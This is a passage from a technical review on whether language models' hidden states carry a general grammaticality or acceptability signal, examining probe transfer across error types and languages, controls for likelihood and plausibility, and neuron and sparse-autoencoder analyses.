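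These results concern how the model determines which words can come next, and they don't show whether the different mechanisms all feed into one common signal after an error. If they do, transfer should be weaker at the error and broader later in the sentence. Li and Kim's results fit this prediction. Between the error and the full stop, the advantage of matching types falls from 14 points to 7 while the success rate rises. But the advantage may also shrink because details about the particular error fade as the model processes the rest of the sentence. A comparison across layers would be a better test, but Li and Kim used only the final layer.

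### Transfer across languages

Testing a probe on a different language is stricter in one respect, because a probe trained on English can't do well in Chinese by recognising words. Wang and colleagues applied the probes they had trained on damaged English to six other languages without further training. They used two Llama and two Gemma models and left out OLMo, which has limited ability in other languages.

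| Test language | AUC of mean log probability | AUC of English-trained probe |
|---|---|---|
| Swedish | 0.62 to 0.66 | 0.68 to 0.83 |
| Dutch | 0.58 to 0.63 | 0.59 to 0.73 |
| Italian | 0.55 to 0.61 | 0.59 to 0.70 |
| Russian | 0.44 to 0.47 | 0.58 to 0.65 |
| Japanese | 0.57 to 0.59 | 0.57 to 0.70 |
| Chinese | 0.55 to 0.58 | 0.57 to 0.67 |

The probe matched or beat probability in every model and language by this measure. But probability is a weak baseline here, and it did worse than guessing in Russian. Much of the probe's success also comes from Gemma-2-9B, where its AUC was highest in every language. In Llama-3.2-1B, the smallest model, the probe's AUC was at most 0.59 in every language except Swedish.

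Whether the probe or probability does better on minimal pairs depends on the language. In Chinese, the probe identified the good sentence more often than probability did in all four models. In Dutch, probability did better in all four, by 2 to 9 points, so the probe's higher AUC there does not mean that it detects errors better.

Wang and colleagues also trained probes on the six non-English test sets and tested each on the other five languages, using only Llama-3.2-1B. The AUCs ranged from 0.49 to 0.60, and the English-trained probe matched or beat the best of these probes on every test language. They suggest this is because English dominates the training data and therefore the model's representations. Their comparison doesn't isolate this cause, because they trained the English probe on randomly damaged text and the others on linguistic test sets, several of them far smaller. Training probes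 on damaged Swedish or Chinese text would make the comparison fairer.

Li and Kim's fifth experiment compares transfer across languages with transfer within each language. They chose the five models with the strongest signals and tested German, French, Russian, Hebrew and Mandarin Chinese. First they tested probes on each set after fitting them on other sets in the same language. These probes worked in all five languages, with an average accuracy of 61.4%, compared with 66.6% in English. Then they fitted probes on English alone, using BLiMP and a second collection, SCaMP, and tested them on the other languages.

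The success rate fell in all five models. It fell only slightly in the two Llama models, so a direction learned from English worked almost as widely as one learned from the language being tested. It fell drastically in OLMo-7B and Qwen3-4B, although some probes still succeeded. Li and Kim link the Llama result to explicit training on text in many languages. A lack of such training would also explain the drop in OLMo-7B, but not the one in Qwen3-4B, which was also trained on many languages. Qwen3-4B's results show that a model can have a signal that covers several violation types within a language without having the same signal in every language.

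The reverse also occurs. In *Causal Interventions Reveal Typologically Organized Syntactic Mechanisms in Multilingual Language Models*, Boguraev, Nakai and colleagues (2026) searched four models for directions that control a grammatical choice, such as "is" or "are". They replaced the part of a hidden state that lay along the direction with its value from a matching sentence, for example one with "men" in place of "man", and checked whether the model's prediction switched. They tested verb agreement, pronoun gender and filler-gap constructions in up to 15 languages. A direction learned in one language also worked in others, and it worked better the more similar the two languages' grammars were. A direction learned for one construction had significantly less effect on the other two. These directions carry information about which form is right, such as whether the subject is plural, so they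 are not signals of ungrammaticality. But they show that transfer across languages does not by itself prove transfer across violation types.

### A shared direction or many overlapping ones?

Let **a** be the mass-mean direction for one violation type and **b** the direction for another. If we apply a probe fitted on the first type to sentences of the second, its scores for good and bad sentences differ by **a** · **b** on average.

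With entirely separate detectors, **a** and **b** would be at right angles, the gap would be zero and transfer would fail. Something close to this may be true of the smallest models. If instead every error moved the hidden state along the same line and did nothing else, a probe fitted on the wrong type would be as good as one fitted on the right type. The 14-point and 7-point advantages count against that. The larger models must be somewhere in between, and there are at least two ways for them to be there:

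| Violation type | One shared signal plus separate detectors | Overlapping detectors only |
|---|---|---|
| Agreement | (1, 1, 0, 0) | (1, 1, 0) |
| Misplaced "ever" | (1, 0, 1, 0) | (0, 1, 1) |
| Misused reflexive | (1, 0, 0, 1) | (1, 0, 1) |

In the middle column, the first number is a general signal that responds to every type of error, and each of the others responds to only one type. In the right-hand column, each number responds to two types and none responds to all three. In both columns, the gap is 2 within a type and 1 across types, so both predict that a probe fitted on one type will transfer to the others but work better on its own type. A probe fitted on all three types at once would also work in both. In the right-hand column, its direction would be (2/3, 2/3, 2/3), which separates good from bad sentences for every type even though the model has no general signal. Finding one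 direction that works for every type therefore doesn't show that the model computes a general signal.

A later check by Li and Kim has the same problem. They removed from grammaticality directions whatever each had in common with the average of 26 others, and the resulting probes fell to chance. They meant this only to confirm that their removal method works. It doesn't prove that all the directions share one signal, because in both columns a direction treated this way would no longer help with violation types it was not fitted on.

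The overlapping account becomes harder to distinguish from the shared one as the number of violation types grows. If each detector served only two types, with 11 types the gap within a type would be ten times the gap across types, and transfer would be weak. To keep the ratio at two to one, a typical detector would have to respond to about half of all types. Kryvosheieva and colleagues found individual units that are even broader than this. One unit in a Gemma model was among the most responsive 1% for 52 of the 67 BLiMP sets, though no unit was among them for all 67.

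The wide transfer in Llama-3.1-8B therefore suggests a large common component, which the model could represent with one signal or several broad ones. The uneven results for damaged text, the different mechanisms for "any" and "ever", and the failure of Qwen3-4B's English probes in other languages are easier to explain with several signals. The two designs in the table have exactly the same geometry, so further transfer tests of this kind could not distinguish them. Distinguishing them would require evidence about which directions the later parts of the model use.

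## Does the signal track acceptability, grammaticality, likelihood or plausibility?

A probe that works across violation types must detect something those violations share, but that need not be bad grammar. Ungrammatical sentences also tend to be improbable, and people find them unacceptable. Li and Kim tried to rule out such alternatives, as did Wang and colleagues. They give good evidence that the signal isn't just likelihood, but much weaker evidence on whether it is specific to grammar or reflects acceptability more broadly. The 2023 conjecture depends on that distinction.

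### Fitting a probe against likelihood

In their third experiment, Li and Kim trained probes on sentences chosen so that probability was a misleading cue to grammaticality. The sentences came from BLiMP and from SCaMP, an English collection with 134 sets. For each set they tested, they trained the probe on grammatical sentences from the least probable fifth of the remaining material and ungrammatical sentences from the most probable fifth.

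If likelihood and grammar disagree in the training sentences, a probe that relied only on likelihood would learn that improbable sentences are good. It would then be right about half the time or less on the test set, where the good sentences are on average more probable. The researchers also trained probes on sentences where likelihood and grammar agree, and compared both sets of probes with probes trained on an ordinary random sample.

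| Sentences used for fitting | Change in accuracy, range across models |
|---|---|
| Improbable grammatical, probable ungrammatical | −3.2 to +6.1 points |
| Probable grammatical, improbable ungrammatical | −2.6 to +1.5 points |

Except in the smallest models, almost every test that had succeeded with ordinary sampling still succeeded with the misleading sentences.

The probes therefore can't simply be reading out likelihood, though likelihood may still have some influence on them. Even in the strongest models, they classify only about two-thirds of sentences correctly. That is roughly 17 points better than guessing, so a drop of 3.2 points would remove nearly a fifth of the margin.

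The ranking may also reflect sentence length more than word predictability, since each extra token lowers a string's probability. Repeating the experiment with mean log probability per token would show whether length affected the results.

### Probe scores and log probability

Wang and colleagues measured the rank correlation between their probe's scores and log probability. Rank correlation is 1 if two measures put the sentences in the same order and 0 if the two orders are unrelated. The correlation ranged from 0.09 to 0.47 across six models and three test sets, and they conclude that the probe does not simply reproduce probability.

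Even a perfect grammaticality signal would not have a correlation of zero, however, because grammatical sentences are somewhat more probable on average. The AUC of log probability tells us what to expect. If a signal gives all grammatical sentences one score and all ungrammatical sentences a lower one, and q is the share of grammatical sentences, then

rank correlation = √(12 × q × (1 − q)) × (AUC − 0.5)

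Half of BLiMP's sentences are grammatical and the AUC of log probability is about 0.6, so a perfect signal would correlate with log probability at about √3 × 0.1, or 0.17. The middle column below shows the same calculation for each model and test set.

| Test set | Log probability and the correct labels | Log probability and the probe's scores |
|---|---|---|
| BLiMP | 0.14 to 0.20 | 0.23 to 0.31 |
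| CoLA | 0.21 to 0.30 | 0.34 to 0.47 |
| SyntaxGym | 0.03 to 0.07 | 0.09 to 0.30 |

In every model and on every test set, the probe's scores correlate more strongly with log probability than the correct labels do. The probe must therefore be sensitive to something besides grammaticality that also affects probability. This could be likelihood itself, or it could be plausibility or ease of processing, which an acceptability signal should reflect. But the correlations are far too low for the probe to be measuring only log probability.

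Wang and colleagues also gave the probe each sentence's log probability as an extra input, which brought no consistent improvement. The hidden states may already contain this information, so the result does not show that the probe ignores likelihood. To check, the researchers trained a linear regression on undamaged sentences to predict mean log probability from hidden states, then tested it on BLiMP, CoLA and SyntaxGym together. The regression explained 55% to 73% of the variance (R²) when it used the hidden state at every token, and 51% to 68% when it used only the last one. The original probe could therefore have been using likelihood already, in which case supplying it again would add little.

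A clearer test would be to subtract the direction that predicts log probability from the grammaticality direction and measure how well the remainder predicts grammaticality. Li and Kim used this kind of subtraction for plausibility and several other properties, but not for likelihood.

### Implausible sentences

Many kinds of oddity affect a model's output probabilities. *Large Language Model probabilities cannot reliably distinguish between possible and impossible language* (2025) compares surprisal for one syntactic, one semantic and one pragmatic violation, and its results are evidence against treating low probability as a general sign of bad grammar. The grammaticality probes might also fail to separate these kinds of violation.

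Wang and colleagues tested their probe on three sets of grammatical sentence pairs that differ only in plausibility, such as "The actor won the award" and "The actor won the battle". The probe did substantially worse than log probability on these pairs, although it did better on grammatical errors. This supports the view that the probe detects grammaticality specifically, particularly because training on randomly damaged text could easily have taught it to detect nonsense.

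It is weaker evidence against an acceptability signal, which need not separate that pair either, because a sentence about an actor winning a battle sounds fine even though the event is unexpected. The study that supplied the pairs also used impossible events, such as "The laptop bought the teacher", which people would presumably rate much lower. Splitting the results by how strange the worse sentence is would make the test more informative.

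SCaMP comes from McCoy and Griffiths (2023), *Modeling rapid language learning by distilling Bayesian priors into artificial neural networks*, a study of how networks can learn grammar from limited text. It allows a different comparison because each of its sets has a plausible and an implausible version. In the implausible version, every sentence, grammatical or not, combines a verb with a noun that doesn't fit its meaning. An invented example is the pair "The pencil admires the clouds" and "The pencil admire the clouds".

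Li and Kim fitted probes on plausible sets and tested them on both the plausible and implausible versions. They reasoned that a probe tracking acceptability should do poorly on the implausible version, because all its sentences are anomalous. But mean accuracy was only 1.06 points lower on the implausible version. Across models, the change ranged from a gain of 0.6 points to a loss of 4.3. When a probe succeeded on the plausible version of a set, it also succeeded on the implausible version 90% of the time on average.

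The prediction assumes that a sentence with two faults is no worse than a sentence with one. If faults add up instead, an acceptability signal could pass this test easily. Suppose that grammar raises or lowers a sentence's score by 2, and plausibility raises or lowers it by 1:

| | Grammatical | Ungrammatical |
|---|---|---|
| Plausible | 3 | −1 |
| Implausible | 1 | −3 |

A probe that divides the sentences at a score of zero gets all four right, even though plausibility has half as much influence as grammar. It would fail only if plausibility had at least as much influence as grammar. The small drop therefore rules out a signal that treats all anomalies alike, but not one that responds mainly to grammar and partly to plausibility, as human ratings might. The difference in average score between plausible and implausible grammatical sentences would measure plausibility's influence directly,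 but Li and Kim report only accuracy and success rates.

### Transfer between grammar and other contrasts

If grammatical errors and other flaws lower the same general score, a probe for one should detect the other. Li and Kim's fourth experiment tests this with 26 sets whose contrasts don't involve grammar:

| Material | Number of sets | Contrast |
|---|---|---|
| Descriptions of events | 6 | probable, improbable, impossible or inconceivable, two at a time |
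| Sentences with human ratings | 9 | high or low on a scale, such as how easy the sentence is to picture |
| Factual statements | 11 | true or false |

Probes fitted on grammar succeeded on 11.2% of tests with these sets, and probes fitted on these sets succeeded on 11.5% of tests with BLiMP. Probes fitted on one BLiMP set and tested on another succeeded on 55.9% of tests.

Li and Kim accept that the overlap is too large to dismiss and conclude that the probes capture mainly grammaticality, along with some general acceptability. But the low average exaggerates the separation, because many of the contrasts have little to do with acceptability. For example, a false statement about where a city is sounds just as natural as a true one. Even an ideal acceptability signal should fail on the 11 sets that contrast true and false statements, and probably on those that contrast exciting sentences with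 calm ones.

Li and Kim report that the successes were concentrated in a few sets. If they all fell among the six sets about events, the success rate there would be 11.2% × 26/6, or 49%, not far below the 55.9% for grammar. The true rate is probably lower, but we can't conclude from the 11.2% average alone that transfer from grammar to plausibility is rare.

There is separate evidence that models represent plausibility along its own directions. In *Is This Just Fantasy?*, Lepori, Hu and colleagues (2025) studied events such as chilling a drink using ice (probable), snow (improbable), fire (impossible) and "yesterday" (inconceivable). For each pair of categories, they found a direction by averaging the differences between hidden states at the full stop, which is essentially the method Li and Kim used. In models with at least 2 billion parameters, these directions classified sentences from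 other datasets at least as well as string probability did.

Lepori and colleagues also compared the plausibility directions with human ratings of 2,000 varied sentences. Scores along the direction from improbable to impossible correlated with ratings of both grammaticality and whether the sentence made sense. The raters could have confused the two, since people without training in linguistics may mark a senseless sentence as ungrammatical.

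### Subtracting the shared part

In the last part of the experiment, Li and Kim tried to remove whatever the grammaticality direction shares with the other contrasts. If θ is the grammaticality direction and φ is the direction for another contrast, the corrected direction is

θ(new) = θ − [(θ · φ) / (φ · φ)] × φ

This subtracts the part of θ that points along φ, leaving a direction at right angles to φ. For example, suppose a space has three coordinates, for general acceptability, grammar alone and plausibility alone. Let the grammaticality direction θ be (1, 1, 0), with equal parts of general acceptability and grammar, and the plausibility direction φ be (1, 0, 1), with equal parts of general acceptability and plausibility. Then θ · φ is 1 and φ · φ is 2, so we subtract half of φ from θ and get (0.5, 1, −0.5).

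Li and Kim did this in two ways. They first set φ to the average direction of all 26 other contrasts. Averaging could dilute a component that only a few contrasts share, so they also tried setting φ to the single contrast direction most similar to θ. In both cases the corrected probes performed almost the same as the originals, with the largest changes in smaller models. Li and Kim conclude that grammaticality is a distinct signal from acceptability.

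The subtraction may change the probes only slightly even if θ and φ overlap. It removes a share of θ's squared length equal to the squared cosine between θ and φ, so with a cosine of 0.2 it removes only 4%. A cosine of 0.2 would still be a real overlap, because two random directions in a 4,096-dimensional space typically have an absolute cosine of about 0.016.

We can also estimate the effect on accuracy by assuming that the original probe is right 66.6% of the time, the average for Li and Kim's five strongest models in English. We also assume that scores follow bell curves and that hidden states vary equally in all directions, which is a simplification.

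| Cosine between the two directions | Squared length removed | Accuracy after subtraction |
|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 4% | 66.3% |
| 0.5 | 25% | 64.5% |
| 0.7 | 49% | 62.0% |
| 0.9 | 81% | 57.4% |
| 0.99 | 98% | 52.4% |

The toy example has a cosine of 0.5. General acceptability makes up half of its grammaticality direction, and removing the overlap would lower the probe's accuracy by only about 2 points. We would therefore see nearly unchanged accuracy with no overlap, a small overlap or even a moderate one. The result does count against the hypothesis Li and Kim set out to test, that the grammaticality direction is only an acceptability direction.

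Li and Kim's control used the average of 26 other grammaticality directions as φ, and the probes fell to chance. But this is bound to happen if grammaticality directions have much in common. Averaging keeps what they share and cancels most of the rest, so subtracting the average removes the part that helps with new violation types. If Li and Kim fitted each of these probes on a mixture of sets, as in their third experiment, the directions would already be almost identical. The control shows that the method detects near-total overlap, but the bottom rows of the table suggest that it would miss a much smaller overlap.

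Publishing the cosines would help more than another accuracy test. Li and Kim could also remove several directions at once. If θ had a cosine of 0.2 with each of six plausibility directions at right angles to one another, removing one would take away 4% of θ's squared length and removing all six would take away 24%.

### What a signal for grammar alone would mean for the conjecture

Some researchers use "acceptability" and "grammaticality" interchangeably, as *Grammaticality Representation in ChatGPT as Compared to Linguists and Laypeople* (2024) does, to mean an intuition about how good a sentence is grammatically. On that narrow definition, a general signal of grammaticality would confirm the 2023 conjecture. It would also be enough to explain the small effect that Sinha and colleagues observed with mismatched prefixes, since their BLiMP prefixes contained only errors of grammar.

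On the broader definition, an acceptability signal should also respond, by degrees, to nonsense and to sentences that overload memory. The more successfully Li and Kim show that their signal does not respond to these, the less it resembles a general sense of acceptability. Their results are good evidence that models distinguish grammar from likelihood, but that is a different claim from the conjecture that models represent acceptability in this broader sense.

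A model could also represent grammaticality and plausibility separately and never combine them. A researcher could then add the two scores and predict human acceptability ratings quite well, even though the model computes no such sum. To test for a combined signal, researchers need sentences that are clearly grammatical but unacceptable, or clearly ungrammatical but acceptable.

### Centre embedding

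Each extra level of centre embedding makes a sentence less acceptable without making it ungrammatical. *Large Language Models as Proxies for Theories of Human Linguistic Cognition* (2025) gives the example "The mouse that the cat that the dog chased bit died". A signal that tracks acceptability should be much lower for this sentence than for "The mouse that the cat bit died", while a signal that tracks grammaticality should be about the same for both.

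Deeply embedded sentences hardly ever occur in natural text, as *Large Linguistic Models* (2023) points out, so a low score could simply reflect their rarity. An experimenter could control for this by comparing them with easy-to-follow sentences that are just as improbable, for instance because they contain rare names. People also find deep embeddings easier when the innermost noun is a pronoun, as in "The mouse that the cat that I chased bit died". An acceptability signal should show the same improvement, even after the experimenter corrects for probability.

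Existing tests have mostly checked whether models get the structure right. *A Systematic Assessment of Syntactic Generalization in Neural Language Models* (2020) pairs "The painting that the artist painted deteriorated" with a version that swaps the two verbs. A model that scores the original higher has matched each verb to its subject, but this result doesn't show whether the model treats deeper embedding as worse.

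In *Language models align with human judgments on key grammatical constructions* (2024), Hu, Levy and their co-authors found that models fell clearly short of a perfect score on minimal pairs only for centre embedding. People also did badly on it, with 47.1% of their judgements correct. The construction seems hard for both, but the causes could differ. People run out of memory, whereas a model may just have seen too few examples. *Large Language Models as Proxies for Theories of Human Linguistic Cognition* argues that current models offer no good explanation of why difficulty grows with each level of embedding.

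No one seems to have published a comparison of a grammaticality probe's average scores on grammatical sentences with single and double centre embedding. Li and Kim could make this comparison from their existing experiments, which included SCaMP's sets of both kinds.

### Grammatical illusions

Grammatical illusions are defective sentences that sound acceptable. A signal that tracks acceptability should score them higher than ordinary sentences with comparable faults, but one that tracks grammaticality should not.

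In *Can Language Models Be Tricked by Language Illusions?*, Zhang, Gibson and Davis (2023) tested this with output probabilities from four models: BERT, RoBERTa, GPT-2 and a version of GPT-3. They studied three illusions, with 32 items for each. For each item, they compared the illusion with a similar sentence that people readily reject. They measured the surprisal of a critical word and perplexity, which is based on the average surprisal over the whole sentence.

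| Illusion | Models that favoured it over the rejected sentence |
|---|---|
| More people have been to Russia than I have | BERT and RoBERTa, by perplexity only |
| No head injury is too trivial to be ignored | RoBERTa and GPT-3, by surprisal only |
| The hunter who no villager believed to be trustworthy will ever shoot a bear | all four, by surprisal only |

Most people take the head-injury sentence to mean that we should treat every head injury, but it literally means that we should ignore them all. In the hunter sentence, "ever" needs a negative word, but "no" is in the wrong place to license it.

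The hunter result looks human-like, but the models differ from people when the negative word is "didn't", "did not" or "never". People don't fall for the illusion with these words, but the models did on at least some measures. Zhang and colleagues describe the models as more easily tricked than people in these cases. A likely reason is that any earlier negative word makes "ever" more probable, which requires no sense of acceptability. These models are old, so the results are weak evidence about current ones.

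*When Context Misleads* (2026) reports a related error in ten models that had been exposed to Dutch. The models showed coherence illusions, in which a reader fails to notice that a story has stopped making sense. This finding is about whole passages rather than the grammar of single sentences, but it suggests that human-like errors are not limited to the models of 2023.

The closest evidence on hidden states concerns agreement errors like "The key to the cabinets are on the table". *Probing Syntax in Large Language Models* (2025) used a probe that reconstructs which words depend on which. When another noun stood between the subject and the verb, the probe tended to link the verb to both nouns, and it made more mistakes when the verb had the wrong form. The hidden states may therefore reflect a confusion similar to the one that makes people overlook the error. The effect could also come from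 the probe, which seems to be sensitive to the distance between words.

Researchers could apply this to a grammaticality probe by comparing "The key to the cabinets are on the table" with "The key to the cabinet are on the table". Both are ungrammatical, but people miss the error more often in the first. BLiMP's sets with distracting nouns don't provide this comparison, because they contrast a correct verb with an incorrect one after the same nouns.

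### Nonsense words

Replacing the words of a sentence with invented ones removes most of its meaning and its familiar phrases. *Do Syntactic Probes Probe Syntax?* (2021) created such "Jabberwocky" sentences by swapping real words for pseudowords of the same grammatical category. *Colorless green recurrent networks dream hierarchically* (2018) used a milder method, writing nonsense with real words. SCaMP's implausible sets are also nonsense made of real words, and Li and Kim's probes already work on them. Li and Kim leave pseudowords to future work.

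Sankaranarayanan, Hadfield-Menell and Mueller (2025) ran the most relevant study of pseudowords, *Disjoint Processing Mechanisms of Hierarchical and Linear Grammars in Large Language Models*, and looked for individual neurons rather than a direction. They gave six models ten labelled examples and then asked whether a new sentence was grammatical. Some tests used ordinary grammar, in which "a woman reads a chapter" is correct and "a woman reads chapter a" is not. Others used artificial rules based on word position. For example, one rule makes "doesn't" the fifth word, so "a woman reads a doesn't chapter" is correct.

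The researchers identified the 1% of neurons that contributed most to the right answer for each grammar. Ordinary grammars in English, Italian and Japanese shared many of these neurons with one another but few with the artificial rules. The researchers then replaced each English word with a fixed nonsense word and repeated the test. The models' accuracy was closer to chance, but the important neurons for ordinary English grammar were largely the same. Disabling the neurons found with real English also lowered accuracy on the nonsense version.

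Sankaranarayanan and colleagues considered whether there might be an abstract acceptability mechanism that isn't tied to natural language. They expected it to appear among the neurons for artificial rules, and to matter more for nonsense sentences than the neurons for ordinary grammar. Instead, the neurons for ordinary grammar mattered more for those sentences. The shared mechanism therefore seems specific to sentences built like ordinary language, and seems to depend only a little on what the words mean.

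A simpler explanation for part of this is that a model could learn from ten examples which word ends the bad sentences and ignore the rest of the structure. In the ordinary grammars, every bad sentence was made by swapping the last two words, so the English ones end in "a" or "the". The nonsense version replaces each of these with a fixed nonsense word. The researchers also warn that asking for a judgement may prime a model to attend to grammar, so the same neurons may do something else during ordinary prediction.

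A grammaticality probe would be a useful addition because it doesn't require prompting the model for a judgement. If a probe fitted on real sentences separated "The wugs dax the blick" from "The wugs daxes the blick", its success would be hard to attribute to plausibility or memorised phrases. But this test can't separate grammaticality from acceptability, since people presumably prefer the first sentence too. A failure would also be ambiguous, because tokenizers usually split unfamiliar words into several pieces, and the model might not identify which words are nouns.

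### Graded human ratings

Human ratings offer the most direct test, and the work on plausibility shows how to run it. Lepori and colleagues took descriptions of events that people had classified as possible or impossible. From a sentence's scores along three plausibility directions, they predicted what proportion of people would call the event possible. They fitted the prediction on the other sentences in the collection and compared it with one based on log probability. Here are some of the results for Gemma-2-9B:

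| Someone is about to … | People who said "possible" | Predicted from plausibility directions | Predicted from log probability |
|---|---|---|---|
| clean a car | 100% | 99% | 70% |
| clean a cloud | 5% | 9% | 57% |
| stay awake for 5 days | 53% | 67% | 63% |
| stay awake for 5 years | 5% | 25% | 60% |

The researchers fitted the directions on sentences with all-or-nothing labels, but the directions still reflect people's disagreement about staying awake for five days. A grammaticality direction might likewise track how acceptable people find a sentence.

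LI-Adger has suitable ratings, but the test should compare sentences with the same label, because any probe that separates good from bad sentences will correlate to some extent with ratings across the whole collection. Among sentences that linguists consider grammatical, an acceptability signal should score the natural ones above the awkward ones, while a pure grammaticality signal should not. Li and Kim also had grammaticality ratings for the sentences in their study of how easy a sentence is to picture, but they used those ratings only to discard sentences that scored 4 or lower, which left 1,542.

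Adding the plausibility directions to the same analysis would show whether the model combines grammaticality and plausibility. If the grammaticality direction alone predicts ratings as well as all the directions together, it already includes plausibility and is better described as an acceptability direction. If adding the plausibility directions substantially improves the prediction, the model keeps at least some plausibility information separate.

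## Where in the network is the signal, and what is it made of?

A probe's direction doesn't show which layers build up the signal, or whether a handful of components or many thousands carry it. Li and Kim examined only the last layer, so their results don't help with either question. Wang and colleagues compared all the layers, then searched for the individual numbers in the hidden states that carry most of the signal.

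### Layers and units

Wang and colleagues' probes detected damaged text best at these layers:

| Model | Number of layers | Best layer |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-1B | 16 | 10 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 32 | 11 |
| Gemma-2-2B | 26 | 8 |
| Gemma-2-9B | 42 | 18 |
| OLMo-2-7B | 32 | 14 |
| OLMo-3-7B | 32 | 15 |

The best layers for reading the signal are roughly a third to two-thirds of the way through the network. The model may detect errors earlier, since each layer adds its output to the hidden state it receives, and information from layer 5 may still be readable in layer 30. The ranking of layers is based on randomly damaged text and could be different for subtler errors.

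For the second search, the researchers joined the last token's hidden states from all layers into one long vector. In Llama-3.1-8B this has about 131,000 units, which the paper calls neurons. They fitted a probe that minimises

−(average log probability of the correct label) + α × (sum of the absolute weights)

Their main probe penalised squared weights instead, which leaves many tiny weights in place because a weight of 0.01 adds only 0.0001 to the penalty. Under a penalty on absolute values, the same weight adds 0.01, so it stays nonzero only if it noticeably improves the predictions. Raising α therefore sets more weights to exactly zero. The researchers raised α until between 0.5% and 0.01% of the units were left, then fitted an ordinary probe on only those units.

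Even the smallest sets, with about ten units, worked well on BLiMP. Random sets of the same size also did fairly well, but the gap between the two widened as the sets got smaller.

A random set of units can do well if every unit carries a little of the signal. If each unit alone had an AUC of 0.53, and the units' values followed bell curves and varied independently, ten units together would reach an AUC of 0.59, a hundred would reach 0.77, and 650 (0.5% of the units in Llama-3.1-8B) would reach 0.97. Real units are correlated, so the gain would be smaller, but the example shows how a signal can be easy to read without having a particular location.

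The selected units came from many layers, with a high concentration in the last one. This is compatible with the finding that middle layers work best, because a single-layer probe can combine thousands of weak units, whereas the absolute penalty favours units that are informative on their own. The signal may be strongest overall in the middle layers but concentrated in fewer units in the last.

The concentration could also be an artefact of scale. Later layers tend to contain larger numbers, so a probe can use them with smaller weights, which are penalised less. Rescaling all the units beforehand would prevent this, but Wang and colleagues mention rescaling only for the single-layer probes.

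Ten units are thus enough to read much of the signal, but the model may not rely on those ten. If several units carry the same information, the penalty keeps one and drops the others. A simple check would be to remove the selected units, select ten more from the rest and repeat. If accuracy stayed high for many rounds, that would show that the signal is not confined to a small set of units.

### Do different errors involve the same units?

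Kryvosheieva and colleagues looked for the units that respond most to each of BLiMP's 67 sets, in seven models with 1.5 billion to 7.2 billion parameters. They recorded each unit's absolute value at the last token of every sentence and used a t-test to measure how reliably it differed between good and bad sentences. For each set, they kept the 1% of units with the highest scores.

When they split a set in half and repeated the search on each half, the two lists shared 63% to 95% of their units. About 1% would be expected by chance, and the researchers found the same 1% when they randomly labelled half of the grammatical sentences "ungrammatical". They then compared the lists for different sets:

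| Sets compared | Average share of units in common |
|---|---|
| Both on agreement between determiner and noun | 69% |
| Both on agreement between subject and verb | 40% |
| Both on agreement of reflexives and similar words | 23% |
| Two different kinds of agreement | 15% to 23% |
| Agreement and another violation type | 6% to 8% |

Agreement therefore seems to be a real category for these models, unlike other categories that linguists recognise. Sets about quantifiers, for example, share few units even with one another. Kryvosheieva and colleagues conclude that models don't have general-purpose units for syntax.

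An overlap of 6% to 8% is still several times that expected by chance, so there might be a small general component. One of their controls makes this less likely. They replaced a noun or verb in grammatical sentences with another of similar length and frequency, which changed the meaning but broke no rule. Of the agreement units, 13% also responded to this change. The researchers emphasise that this is lower than the overlap between different kinds of agreement. But it is higher than the overlap between agreement and other grammatical errors, so the units those errors share may respond to many kinds of change in a sentence.

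The method could also miss a general signal. A unit with a value of 2 for every good sentence and −2 for every bad one would be a perfect detector, but the two values are identical once the sign is removed. The signal could also be a direction that combines thousands of weak units, none of which rank in the top 1%.

In a finer search, the researchers examined what each layer adds to the hidden state, separating the attention heads from the feed-forward part, which processes each token on its own. Agreement mainly involved feed-forward units, which for subject-verb agreement were concentrated in the final layers. Misplaced "ever" and filler-gap errors mainly involved attention units, mostly in the initial layers. Few units of either kind were in the middle layers.

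This is compatible with Wang and colleagues' result, because a probe on a middle layer has access to everything the earlier layers have added. But it leaves open how a middle layer can reveal agreement errors if most of the relevant units come later. Perhaps the information is already there, but no single unit stands out.

Setting the selected units to zero lowered accuracy on minimal pairs by an average of 7.6 points, compared with 1.7 for random units. The effect ranged from 0.8 points in DeepSeek's model to 20.9 in Gemma. Setting units to an average value instead of zero lowered accuracy by 7.9 points for the selected units and 5.8 for random ones, so the evidence that the selected units have a special role depends partly on how one disables them.

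### How a sparse autoencoder works

A single unit is often hard to interpret. *Large Language Models Share Representations of Latent Grammatical Concepts* (Brinkmann, Wendler and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a unit in a small model that responded to academic citations, English dialogue, web requests and Korean text. A model with more concepts than units can represent each concept as a direction across many units, so that each unit helps represent many concepts.

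A sparse autoencoder is a separate network that tries to recover those directions. It learns a large dictionary of them and rewrites each hidden state as a sum of a few entries. *Building Auditable AI Text Detectors with Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) gives the standard form. The first step turns a hidden state h into a list f of activations, one for each entry:

f = ReLU(W₁h + b₁)

W₁ is a table of learned weights, b₁ is a list of constants, and ReLU replaces negative numbers with zero. The second step rebuilds the hidden state by multiplying each entry's direction by its activation and adding the results:

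ĥ = W₂f + b₂

The columns of W₂ are the directions in the dictionary. Training minimises

loss = ‖h − ĥ‖² + λ × (sum of the activations)

The first term is the squared distance between the original hidden state and the rebuilt one. The second is the sparsity penalty, which pushes most activations to zero, and λ sets the balance between the two.

Suppose a hidden state is (3, 4) and the dictionary contains the directions (1, 0), (0, 1) and (0.6, 0.8). The first two directions together rebuild the state exactly, with activations of 3 and 4. The third direction alone also rebuilds it exactly, with an activation of 5, since 5 × 0.6 = 3 and 5 × 0.8 = 4. If λ is 0.1, the loss is 0.7 with the first two directions and 0.5 with the third, so training favours using the third alone.

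Instead of using such a penalty, many recent autoencoders keep a fixed number of the largest activations, perhaps 64, and set the rest to zero. In either case, nobody labels the entries in advance, so researchers have to work out what an entry represents from the text that activates it.

### Searching a dictionary for acceptability

A search for an acceptability entry could have four steps:

1. Run minimal pairs from several violation types through the model, and record every entry's activation at the error and at the full stop.
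2. Rank the entries by how well they separate the good sentences from the bad.
3. Test the best entries on violation types that played no part in the ranking.
4. Test the survivors on sentences where acceptability, grammaticality and likelihood diverge.

*Encoding and Propagation of Grammatical Number in Large Language Models* (Solinsky and Pakhomov, 2026) ranks entries by Cliff's delta, the chance that a random activation from one group exceeds one from the other, minus the chance of the reverse. This equals 2 × AUC − 1, so the paper's cut-off of 0.7 corresponds to an AUC of 0.85. *A Unifying Perspective on Language Model Representations* (2026) similarly scores an entry by how often it activates more when a concept is present than when it is absent.

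A simpler method ranks entries by the difference between their average activations on good and bad sentences, but this favours entries with large values. An entry that rises from 0 to 0.5 on every bad sentence is a perfect detector, but it would rank below one whose average rises from 50 to 52 with a standard deviation of 20, which has an AUC of only about 0.53.

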